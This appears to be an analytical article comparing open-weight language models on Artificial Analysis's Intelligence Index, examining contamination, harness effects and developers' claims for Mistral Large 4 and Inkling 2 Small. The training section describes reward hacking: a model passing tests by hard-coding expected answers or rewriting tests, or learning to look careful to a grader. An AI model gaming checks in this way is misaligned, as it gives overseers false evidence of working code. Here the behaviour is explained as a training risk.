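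To test for contamination directly, someone could write new questions that match an old public test in subject and difficulty, and keep them secret. Contaminated models would score lower on the new questions than on the old ones. Artificial Analysis did something slightly similar when it revised AA-Omniscience, removing the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy. Models' scores on the test's own scale, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, fell by only 2 points on average. Inkling-Small's accuracy rose from 31% to 32%. But nine-tenths of the original questions had always been private, so these results are weak evidence about contamination on fully public tests.

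If open models improve much faster on Terminal-Bench-Science than on FrontierCode over the next few months, developers are probably tuning their models to Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public.

Le Fil IA points out that when tests are private, outsiders can no longer check the questions and have to trust the evaluator. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't ensure that a test measures anything useful. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means raising a model's score on a chosen test step by step. Lambert considers this expensive but well understood, whereas there is no comparably clear method for creating meaningful tests of the best models. He also thinks people underrate how hard independent evaluation is.

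### The Progress Index

Because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests, its old scores are a poor record of progress. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the models had clearly improved.

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. According to 杨, it puts the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale and draws on the method of Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis uses it on its *AI Trends* page to chart open-weight models against closed ones over time, using each model's best effort setting.

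The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and uses a relation like the one above. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has different questions every year, but a score from 2015 is comparable with one from 2025 because some questions appear in more than one exam. Examiners use these shared questions to work out how hard the new ones are. With AI, models that have taken both old and new tests can serve the same purpose. If every model gets 15% on a new test, the test's estimated difficulty is high and the models' estimated capabilities stay roughly the same.

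Datamager built a similar index from Artificial Analysis's published results. On that index, the best open-weight model in August 2026, Kimi K3, scored 1846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900. The 54-point gap was the smallest since the series began in early 2023. At datamager's estimated rates of progress, 302 to 519 points a year, Kimi K3 was one to two months behind.

This kind of scale corrects for harder tests, but contamination can still distort it. If a developer has trained a model on a public test, the extra correct answers raise the model's estimated capability just as real ability would.

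## Mistral Large 4, the model that was displaced

Mistral Large 4 has 26 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The previous best Mistral model on that version, Mistral Medium 3.5, has 5 points on Artificial Analysis's page for the company. Maier calls the increase a "real jump" for Mistral but describes the new model as "mid-pack" overall, since it came tenth of the 23 models in Artificial Analysis's comparison.

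### Design and training

Mistral Large 4 takes text and images as input and produces text, including code. Its context window, the amount of material it can consider at once, is one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. A large window helps with agentic tasks because the record of the model's earlier steps keeps growing.

The model has about 1.05 trillion total parameters. Mistral put the number of active parameters at 49 billion when it introduced the model, and Stanciuc reported 52 billion three weeks later. According to Maier, the larger figure includes the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers that the rest of the model can process, and the output layer, which gives every possible next token a probability.

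Each token passes through 4 of the 128 experts, or about 3%, but nearly 5% of the total parameters are active because some parts of the model process every token. These include the shared expert, which can learn patterns common to most tokens so that the other experts can specialise, and the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it.

Mistral also released a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Stanciuc reported that it runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. The model would need about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per weight, but four B200s have a little over 700 in total, so the quantised weights must take up well under a byte each.

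Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen reported that training took roughly two months, which would be about 5.5 million GPU-hours. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the computing cluster is in France and has a capacity of 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan).

The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. This may matter a great deal to Mistral's European customers, but it does little to raise the model's score on the Intelligence Index, which is mostly in English.

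### From the preview to the released weights

After the preview of 6 October, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favor the approaches that work. Customer feedback guided the training, according to Stanciuc. Early testers had asked for more control over how long the model reasons, so Mistral added low and medium modes to the existing high one. The low mode replaced an option to turn reasoning off, and high is the default.

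| | Preview | Released model, high | Released model, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| Minutes per index task | 24.9 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Cost per index task | $5.54 | $2.06 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, in the Coding Agent Index | 28% | 41% | – |

The model became much cheaper and faster but scored only slightly higher. Its cost per task fell by 63% because Mistral lowered its prices and the model used fewer tokens. Mistral now charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Cached input, which is text the server has already processed, costs $0.07 per million tokens.

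Nolan reported that, on Artificial Analysis's figures, the preview cost over four times as much per task as comparable open models. If those models' costs stayed the same, a 63% cut would still leave Mistral Large 4 about one and a half times as expensive.

Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10% in the Intelligence Index, so the 13-point gain there would add 1.3 points to the index. The whole index rose by one point. Either the scores on the other eight tests hardly changed on balance, or the model improved less on the index's version of Terminal-Bench, which uses a different harness.

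Some of the Terminal-Bench gain may also come from shorter outputs. According to Terminal-Bench, the remaining errors in version 4.0 are mostly refusals and cases where a model exceeds its output token limit. Mistral reports that the released model writes 30% fewer output tokens on this test than the preview did. A model that writes less will hit the limit less often, so it may finish more of the tasks it is able to solve.

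### The claim to be the best open-weight model for coding

Mistral called the released model the "best open-weight model for coding" in its announcement. It based this claim partly on the Coding Agent Index, a separate Artificial Analysis ranking of models used within coding software. The model scored 48 on that index, one point behind GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Mistral described the two as "effectively tied" in the same announcement. Nolan, however, reported Mistral as saying that its model narrowly beat all other open models on the index.

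The Coding Agent Index is the simple average of scores on three tests, which cover changing software projects, working in a terminal and answering questions about how existing code behaves. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* recommends reading the average alongside the three individual scores.

The improved model's 48 on this index is lower than the preview's 49.8, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in October. It replaced DeepSWE, a software engineering test, with an earlier version of FrontierCode and changed how it grades the questions about code. Mistral gave the preview's results as 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on the questions about code and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. Raising only the Terminal-Bench result to 41% would have brought the average to 54. Artificial Analysis changed two of the tests again in November, so the 48 is not comparable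 with scores on the current version either.

Mistral has a better argument on efficiency. Its model used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 and scored almost the same. This doesn't necessarily make it 47% cheaper, because Artificial Analysis counts cached input tokens, for which Mistral charges a tenth of the normal input price. But a company that runs the model on its own machines has to process all those tokens, and would notice the difference when agents work for hours.

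The other support comes from individual tests and people's preferences. The table collects the results Mistral published. For the last column, graders compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | How often graders preferred Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 56% |
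| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | – | 22% |

Mistral Large 4 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.4 points on FrontierCode. Each of the test's 132 tasks is worth almost 0.8 points, so the lead amounts to about half a task.

Mistral's comparison leaves out the 28% that Artificial Analysis had given DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same test two days earlier. The omission may be innocent, because Artificial Analysis tested a version labelled 1017, while Mistral's FrontierCode chart has no such label and may refer to an older version. But Mistral knew about the 1017 version, which appears in its Coding Agent Index charts.

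Mistral Large 4 itself seems to do worse when Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode. Raschka's coding score of 18.9 for the model weights FrontierCode at 60% and Terminal-Bench at 40%. The model scored 25% on Terminal-Bench, so its FrontierCode result must be about 15%, roughly half of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek therefore clearly led when Artificial Analysis ran both models in the same harness, although Mistral had cited FrontierCode as evidence of its own lead.

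The preference tests, run by the data company Surge AI, are the strongest part of Mistral's case. Mistral's 64% win rate against GLM-5.3 is a substantial margin, and it is consistent with an earlier test in which professional annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. Mistral's preview averaged 3.74 in that test, ahead of GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59) but behind Claude Opus 5 (4.22). However, graders may prefer clear, well-explained code even when it has a fault that an automated test would catch. Maier also cautions that many of the numbers in Mistral's favor come from Mistral or from evaluations it commissioned.

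None of these comparisons includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due six days later. On Artificial Analysis's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of Mistral Large 4 on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode. Mistral Large 4 was one of the best coding models that people could download on 29 October, and perhaps the one programmers liked most. Mistral's evidence does not show that it was the best, and that claim became much harder to defend once Kimi K3.1 Pro was available.

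Stock also called the model the best open-weight one "on cyber in particular", but in Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index it scores 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The extra training doesn't seem to have helped on every cyber test. The preview scored 82% at reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, and the released model scored 79% on what appears to be the same test.

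### Two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Mistral Large 4 scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index and 25% in its Intelligence Index. Both indexes use the same 66 tasks, with three attempts at each. Luck would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points, even if every attempt were independent, so much of the difference must have another cause, most likely the harness.

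For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs every model in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness in which the model works by typing commands. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* rules out summarising earlier work, so the model always has the full record of what it has done. In the Coding Agent Index, by contrast, each entry combines a model with a harness. The Mistral entry probably used Mistral's own harness, since Mistral said that Artificial Analysis had tested the preview privately before the harness's public launch.

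A harness can affect the result at several points in a task. Suppose a model has to repair a program spread over many files. If it has only a command line, it must write a command for every edit, and a misplaced quotation mark can damage the file. A coding product may provide an editing tool that rejects a faulty change and reports the error. After a few hundred steps, the full record contains a lot of old output that can distract the model, so some harnesses replace that output with a short summary. A harness can also instruct the model to check its work before submitting, which can matter a lot on Terminal-Bench because a single failed check fails the whole attempt.

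Training can widen the gap, because a model adapts to the tools it practises with during reinforcement learning. If Mistral used its own harness for the three extra weeks, some of what the model learned may not help much in mini-swe-agent. That would also help explain why the model gained so much on Terminal-Bench in the Coding Agent Index while its Intelligence Index score rose by only one point.

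In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran two models on the same 80 private programming tasks, once in their developers' own harnesses and once in a neutral one. On average, the harness made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one.

But the average for Claude Opus 4.8 combined two large, opposite effects. Anthropic's harness was 9 points worse on the 61 tasks involving existing software projects and almost 24 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the finding needs another test, but it suggests that a 16-point difference on one kind of task is plausible. The averages also show that a developer's own harness doesn't always give its model an advantage.

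Arjmandi found that scores can also depend on how a test treats runs that time out. Of 81 runs that had reached the time limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution. Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt in the Coding Agent Index that exceeds the limit.

The 41% is probably more relevant to a company that plans to use Mistral's coding software. The 25% is better for comparing models, because the Intelligence Index runs every model in the same harness for this test. The one-point lead over GLM-5.3, 41% to 40%, is between two combinations of model and harness. It would be tiny even if both models had used the same harness, since it represents about two attempts out of 198.

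### A one-point lead

Mistral Large 4 became the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China by one point, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open at 25. By the rough margin of error given earlier, that difference is too small to show which model is better. The lead also depended on Mistral's additional training after the preview and on the effort setting. The preview had only tied Muse Spark Open at 25, and at medium effort Mistral Large 4 was two points behind it.

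When Mistral introduced the preview, it described the model as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". That description does not fit version 5 of the index, where Muse Spark Open came within a point of Mistral Large 4. It fits coding much better. In the Coding Agent Index, Mistral Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Muse Spark Open scored 6%. Muse Spark Open probably came so close on the whole index by doing better on several of the other tests.

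## Inkling 2 Small and how it gained 18 points on its predecessor

Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small on 30 July 2026 and Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the older model scores 13 and the newer one 31. Inkling 2 Small is larger and generates about four times as many tokens per task, but most of the gain seems to come from better training, especially for agentic tasks.

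### The Inkling family

Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters. Thinking Machines describes it as one rung on a "ladder" of models of different sizes, according to *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. The company promised that more models in the series would follow soon. The next, Inkling 2 Mini, was released on 20 November and can run on a laptop.

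The table lists the family so far, with scores, token counts and costs from Artificial Analysis. The figures for the newest model come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index, version 5 | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
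| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | 12 | – | $1.35 |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 13 | 37,000 | $0.20 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 | 150,000 | $1.18 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 |

Thinking Machines wrote that the first Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customers to fine-tune. Inkling-Small nearly matched it with less than a third of the parameters. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* gives their scores in July as 41 for Inkling and 40 for Inkling-Small. Inkling-Small is a point ahead on version 5.

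Twelve of Inkling 2 Mini's 24 layers process every token three times, an unusual design that adds computation without adding weights. The model's count of 5.4 billion active parameters includes the repeated passes.

### Architecture

Inkling 2 Small has 48 layers, the processing stages that each token goes through in turn, up from 42 in Inkling-Small. Each token passes through 8 of 384 experts, compared with 6 of 256 plus two shared experts in the old model. About 2.9% of the new model's parameters are active for any one token, down from 4.3%. Thinking Machines therefore more than doubled the total size while increasing the computation per token by only about 40%.

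Both models can take in up to a million tokens, and both combine local and global attention. A local layer relates each token only to recent ones, while a global layer can relate it to all earlier tokens. Raschka explains that 55 of the first Inkling's 66 layers are local, with a window of 512 tokens, and the other 11 are global. Local layers reduce the computation needed for long tasks, because their work per token stops growing once the context is longer than the window.

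Thinking Machines trained the model in NVFP4, an Nvidia number format that uses about four bits for most weights, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, a page of speed measurements from home computers. The files take up about 393 gigabytes, a third less than they would at one byte per weight. Compressing a model after training usually makes it somewhat less accurate, but a model trained in the compact format has already adapted to it.

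The fastest home machine on RigBase's list, an Apple M3 Ultra, generates 31.6 tokens a second with a four-bit version of the model. At that speed, writing the 150,000 tokens of an average index task would take about 80 minutes, not counting the time to read the input.

The biggest design change is in how the model handles images and sound. The first-generation models had no separate encoder. They cut an image into squares of 40 by 40 pixels and passed each square through a few light layers into the language model, and they handled sound in a similar way. Inkling 2 Small has a vision encoder, a network of 292 million parameters that processes the image first. It cuts the image into squares of 20 by 20 pixels and merges them in groups of four, so each merged unit still covers 40 by 40 pixels but can carry more detail. The new model can't take audio. 박 notes that Thinking Machines did not explain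 either change.

The company also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, without mentioning it in the announcement or the model card. 박 found the change in the company's public Tinker example code and counted tokens in some Korean texts. The new tokenizer produced about 31% more tokens than the old one, which makes fine-tuning on Korean text more expensive than it was with Inkling-Small.

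### Training

Thinking Machines credits the higher score to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run". In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large dataset, which for the first Inkling contained 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a software project, and a grader scores each attempt. An attempt may take hundreds of steps. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, but the developer needs many tasks and a grader that is hard to fool. The first Inkling's training included more than 30 million attempts, according to Raschka.

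Thinking Machines did Inkling-Small's later training in stages. It first used on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one, here the first Inkling, provides feedback on them. Two more weeks of reinforcement learning on agentic coding followed. Inkling-Small overtook the first Inkling on reasoning and coding but stayed behind on factual knowledge. In staged training, a later stage can weaken skills learned in an earlier one. A unified run, which mixes different kinds of tasks throughout, reduces that risk.

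Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small to code on hundreds of thousands of long tasks, using several harnesses and several methods of compaction (shortening the record of earlier work when it gets too long). This variety should help customers who use their own software. The company had done something similar with the first Inkling, randomly changing the tools and their formats during training.

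The company also changed how it graded many of the tasks. The usual method is to run automated tests on the model's code and reward the model if the code passes. These tests are objective and take little compute, but they also reward shortcuts. If a function should calculate sales tax and the tests try three prices, a model can pass by storing the three expected answers, or by rewriting the tests if it has access to them. Even code that solves the problem properly may be too badly organized for any maintainer to accept. Thinking Machines therefore added an agentic grader, which judged how the model had approached the problem as well as whether the code worked.

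A grader of this kind may give higher scores to code that looks careful, and the model may then learn to produce that appearance. Thinking Machines had one check on this from outside the training run, because it put early versions of the model on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha to see how they did on real programming work. The company reports that the finished model follows instructions better than the first Inkling and checks its work without being asked.

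Customers can vary how much effort Inkling 2 Small spends, as they can with the first Inkling. In the first Inkling, a system message (an instruction that comes before the user's request) specifies the effort. The model learned to match the length of its work to that instruction through a penalty for each token during training. Inkling 2 Small produced very long outputs in scoring 31.

### Where the 18 points came from

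Each test's contribution to the gain is the change in its result multiplied by its weight. Artificial Analysis published both models' results for most of the tests when it announced the new score. The two terminal results for Inkling-Small come from Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small*, which gives them at high effort instead of the maximum effort used for the score of 13, so the corresponding gains may be slightly too large. The new model's terminal results come from Thinking Machines.

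| Test | Weight | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 912 Elo | 1527 Elo | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 5% | 25% | 3.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 46% | 2.05 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Two figures | Two figures | 1.9 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 12% | 29% | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 0.5% (high effort) | 13.1% | 1.3 |
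| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 0% (high effort) | 5.7% | 0.9 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) and GDP.pdf | 15% | – | – | About 2.5 |
| Whole index | 100% | 13 | 31 | 18 |

The figure for CritPt and GDP.pdf is what remains after subtracting the other gains from 18. Artificial Analysis reported that Inkling 2 Small scored 56% on CritPt v2, up from its predecessor's 34%. Those results must be for the full set of 70 problems, because neither fits the formula for the index, which uses only the 40 hardest. If the index did use them, the increase would be worth 2.2 points.

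For Inkling 2 Small, the seven other tests in the table add up to 25.9 points. A result of 56% on the hard subset would add 5.6 and bring the total to 31.5, even if the model scored zero on GDP.pdf. That is above the unrounded score of 30.6 in Thinking Machines' table. Inkling-Small's total would also be too high. Its five results at maximum effort add up to 10.4 points, and 34% on the hard subset would bring the total to 13.8 before counting the remaining tests. Its published score would then be at least 14, but it is 13.

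Inkling 2 Small probably solved between 30% and 47% of the hard problems, compared with 9.5% for Inkling-Small at high effort. This is a rough estimate based on the 4.7 points that remain for Inkling 2 Small. The best model scored 33% on GDP.pdf when version 5 launched, so Inkling 2 Small probably got no more than 1.65 points from that test, which leaves at least 3 points for CritPt.

AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, contributed more to the gain than any other test, although Thinking Machines discusses coding most in its description of the training. Inkling 2 Small passes 50% of the rubric checks, up from 20% for Inkling-Small. In July, Inkling-Small beat the first Inkling on AA-Briefcase by 917 to 839, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two models passed almost the same share of checks, 20% and 19%, and that better presentation explained much of the difference. The higher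 pass rate in November shows that the content improved as well.

Language models grade AA-Briefcase and part of FrontierCode. Thinking Machines had trained the model with an automated grader, so it may have learned to write answers that such judges score highly. This can't explain the gain on AutomationBench-AA, where a program checks the final state of the simulated applications. The score there rose from 5% to 46%, the largest increase on any test scored in percentages. This added only 2 points to the overall score because the test has a weight of 5%. With FrontierCode's weight of 15%, it would have added 6.

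Leaked questions probably don't explain the gain either. The private tests, which carry 60% of the weight, contributed at least 11.6 of the 18 points (64%), even without counting CritPt. If the model had memorized public test questions, most of the gain should have come from the public tests. It is harder to rule out that Thinking Machines trained on tasks similar to the private ones.

AA-Omniscience contributed 1.9 points to the gain, nearly all of it because Inkling 2 Small declined to answer more often. The two terminal tests have a quarter of the weight but together contributed only about 2 points. Inkling-Small solved almost nothing on them at high effort, while Inkling 2 Small solves 13% of the general tasks and 6% of the scientific ones.

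The contrast between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench fits how Thinking Machines trained the model. The agentic grader assessed much the same qualities as FrontierCode does, whereas Terminal-Bench tests only the final result and covers much more than ordinary programming.

Compaction may matter too. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning used a context window of 256,000 tokens, a quarter of the maximum. The Intelligence Index allows no compaction on Terminal-Bench, so on the longest tasks the model may have to work with records longer than any in that training. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a run with compaction switched on would quickly show whether it is right.

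The improvement is much smaller on older tests. Inkling-Small already scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and Inkling 2 Small scores 82.2%. On FrontierCode, its score is five times its predecessor's. Some other improvements don't appear in the index. On AA-3D, Artificial Analysis's test of interactive 3D scenes, Inkling 2 Small has an Elo rating of 1021, compared with 583 for the first Inkling. The new vision encoder may have helped, since a model can improve a scene more easily if it can see what its code has drawn.

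### What the gain cost

The tokenizer changed, so the fourfold rise in output tokens per task is slightly inexact, but even the 31% difference 박 measured for Korean would explain only a small part of it. The cost per task rose almost sixfold, from $0.20 to $1.18, even though the output price fell from $1.20 to $1.00 per million tokens and the input price stayed at $0.30.

Output accounts for only about 11 cents of the increase, and the other 87 cents come from input. If each step of an agentic task adds k tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record every time, then n steps require it to read this many tokens:

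k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1) / 2

At 1,000 tokens per step, a task of 100 steps requires reading about 5 million tokens, and a task of 200 steps about 20 million. Cached input makes this affordable at $0.03 per million tokens, but doubling the number of steps still quadruples the cost.

At $1.18 per task, Inkling 2 Small is cheaper than the first Inkling, which costs $1.35 and scores 12. It is also much cheaper than Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, which has the same score and costs $7.77, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, which costs $10.02. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28 at maximum effort and costs only $0.15, so a customer who doesn't need the weights can get nearly the same score for about an eighth of the price.

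Inkling-Small's results at two effort settings give a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from longer reasoning alone. It scored 10 at high effort, generating 31 million tokens over the whole index, and 13 at maximum effort, generating 71.6 million. That is about 2.5 points for each doubling of tokens. At that rate, the increase from 37,000 to 150,000 tokens per task, which is two doublings, would account for about 5 of the 18 points. This estimate may be too high, because each further doubling usually helps less.

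The effect of size can be estimated similarly, by comparing Inkling 2 Small with Inkling 2 Mini, which belongs to the same generation and writes almost the same number of tokens per task. Inkling 2 Small scores 11 points more and has 23 times as many total parameters, or about four and a half doublings, so each doubling adds around 2.4 points. Thinking Machines slightly more than doubled the total parameters between Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small, which would add less than 3 points at that rate. The looped layers of Inkling 2 Mini make this comparison less reliable.

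Together the two estimates account for about 8 of the 18 points, leaving about 10 for better training, data and design. Other models in the family support this. Inkling 2 Mini has less than a tenth of Inkling-Small's total parameters but scores 7 points more. The first Inkling has three and a half times as many total parameters as Inkling-Small but scores a point less.

The models compare similarly on computation per task, which Thinking Machines estimated for Inkling-Small as 2 × active parameters × output tokens. By this formula, Inkling 2 Mini uses a little under twice as much computation as Inkling-Small. The first Inkling uses almost four times as much as Inkling-Small but scores no higher on the index.

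Still, the distinction between longer reasoning and better training is somewhat artificial. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's attempts longer, because attempts in which the model checks its work and corrects mistakes succeed more often. A model also has to learn to use the extra tokens well, so Inkling-Small might have gained very little from writing 150,000 tokens per task, if it could have written that many at all.

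### Limitations and the company's own comparison

The stated limitation that matters most to existing customers is that Inkling 2 Small does not support audio. Anyone who built a product on the first Inkling's ability to understand speech has to stay with the older generation or add a separate speech-recognition model.

The announcement also includes a comparison with four other open-weight models on coding and "autoresearch", in which a model carries out AI research tasks by itself. GLM-5.3-Flash is a different model from the GLM-5.3 that scored 32 on the index. In PostTrainBench, a model has to improve another language model by training it, and in Vibe Code Bench it has to build a working application from a description.

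| Test | Inkling 2 Small | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 14.2% | 28.5% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 63.4% | 77.0% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 (hard) | 86.3% | – | – | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 30.8% | 87.7% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9% | 36.8% | 30.5% | – | 31.5% |
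| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 8.1% |

In the comparison its developer published, Inkling 2 Small comes second on four of the six tests and first on none. It beats Muse Spark Open, the only other model in the comparison from outside China, on all five tests for which both have results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, beats it on four of five tests and scores more than twice as high on Terminal-Bench-Science.

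The announcement, however, omits 17 results that 박 counted in the model card, including the 13.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the 82.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Inkling 2 Small trails GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on both tests. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek leads by 2 points in the company's figures (32.6 to 30.6) and by one point in those from Artificial Analysis (32 to 31).

Thinking Machines also chose and ran a test on kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a GPU. Each model had 10 hours to work on 69 optimization tasks and attempted the whole set four times. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 tasks, one fewer than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 1.5 fewer than Kimi K3. Moonshot did best among open-weight developers, with its Kimi K3.1 Pro solving 60.5, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 with 60. GPT-6 Astra led with 63. Inkling 2 Small is much closer to the leading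 models here than on the Intelligence Index, perhaps because these tasks have a clear measure of success and give a model plenty of time to try again.

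## Where the five-point lead over Mistral Large 4 comes from

Inkling 2 Small leads Mistral Large 4 by 31 to 26 in published scores, or by about 4.6 points before rounding. Most of the lead comes from general knowledge and science. Coding accounts for less than half a point, although both companies promote their models heavily for it.

### Coding

Mistral Large 4 seems to be 0.3 index points ahead in coding, going by the FrontierCode results in the developers' announcements. Thinking Machines reports 25.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 for Inkling 2 Small, and Mistral reports 19.7% for Mistral Large 4. At a weight of 15%, the difference gives Inkling 2 Small 0.9 points. Inkling 2 Small loses 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, because it scores 13.1% and Mistral Large 4 scores 25%.

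The 19.7% comes from Cognition's own version of the test, but the index uses a separate implementation run by Artificial Analysis, which now calls it FrontierCode-AA. Going by the coding score Raschka calculated, Mistral Large 4 gets only about 14.8% on that implementation. Artificial Analysis gives Inkling 2 Small 25%, almost exactly what its developer reports, so the correction matters only for Mistral.

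| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, Mistral's reported figure | 25.4% | 19.7% | +0.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0, as the index counts it | 25.4% | About 14.8% | +1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13.1% | 25% | −1.2 |

With the corrected figure, Inkling 2 Small leads by 0.4 points in coding. This is effectively a tie, because the coding part of the difference has a margin of error of 1 to 2 index points, based on the same sampling statistics as before.

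The two models tie, but each is much better than the other at one kind of task. Inkling 2 Small is better at changing an existing software project in a way the maintainer would accept. Its FrontierCode score implies that 25% to 36% of its attempts passed every blocking check, against 15% to 21% for Mistral Large 4. Mistral Large 4 is better at completing varied tasks from the command line. In an average run through the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, it solves 16 or 17 and Inkling 2 Small solves about 9.

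Both differences are probably real, but not certain. The Terminal-Bench gap is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error somewhere between 8 and 13. The FrontierCode gap is almost 11 points, with a margin of error somewhere between 5 and 10. Someone choosing between the models for one of these jobs still has reason to try both.

### The other three categories

The table compares the models by category, using Raschka's scores for Mistral Large 4. Inkling 2 Small's scores come from its individual results and the index weights. Its results on GDP.pdf and the hard CritPt problems are known only as ranges, but together they contribute 4.7 index points, so a higher result on one means a lower result on the other.

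| Category | Inkling 2 Small's results | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 1527 Elo, AutomationBench-AA 46%, GDP.pdf 0–33% | 40.0 to 46.6 | 40.6 | −0.1 to +1.5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 25.4%, Terminal-Bench 13.1% | 20.5 | 18.9 | +0.4 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 5.7%, CritPt 30–47% | 15.6 to 22.2 | 13.0 | +0.7 to +2.3 |
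| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy 34% and hallucination rate 27%, HLE-Diamond 29% | 39.8 | 31.7 | +2.0 |
| Whole index | | 30.6 | 26.0 | +4.6 |

Knowledge work and science together add about 2.2 points to the lead, whatever the exact results on GDP.pdf and CritPt. For example, if Inkling 2 Small scored 10% on GDP.pdf, science would contribute 1.8 points and knowledge work 0.4.

Two points of Inkling 2 Small's lead come from the general category, and they could be due to knowing more or to guessing less. If the two models had the same hallucination rate, Mistral Large 4's AA-Omniscience accuracy and HLE-Diamond score would have to be a combined 20 percentage points lower than Inkling 2 Small's to explain the two points. If Mistral Large 4 matched Inkling 2 Small on both, a hallucination rate of about 67% would explain them. Guessing seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, because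 larger models tend to remember more facts and Mistral Large 4 has almost twice as many parameters, so it would be odd for it to know that much less. A hallucination rate in the sixties is possible, since Inkling-Small's was 61%.

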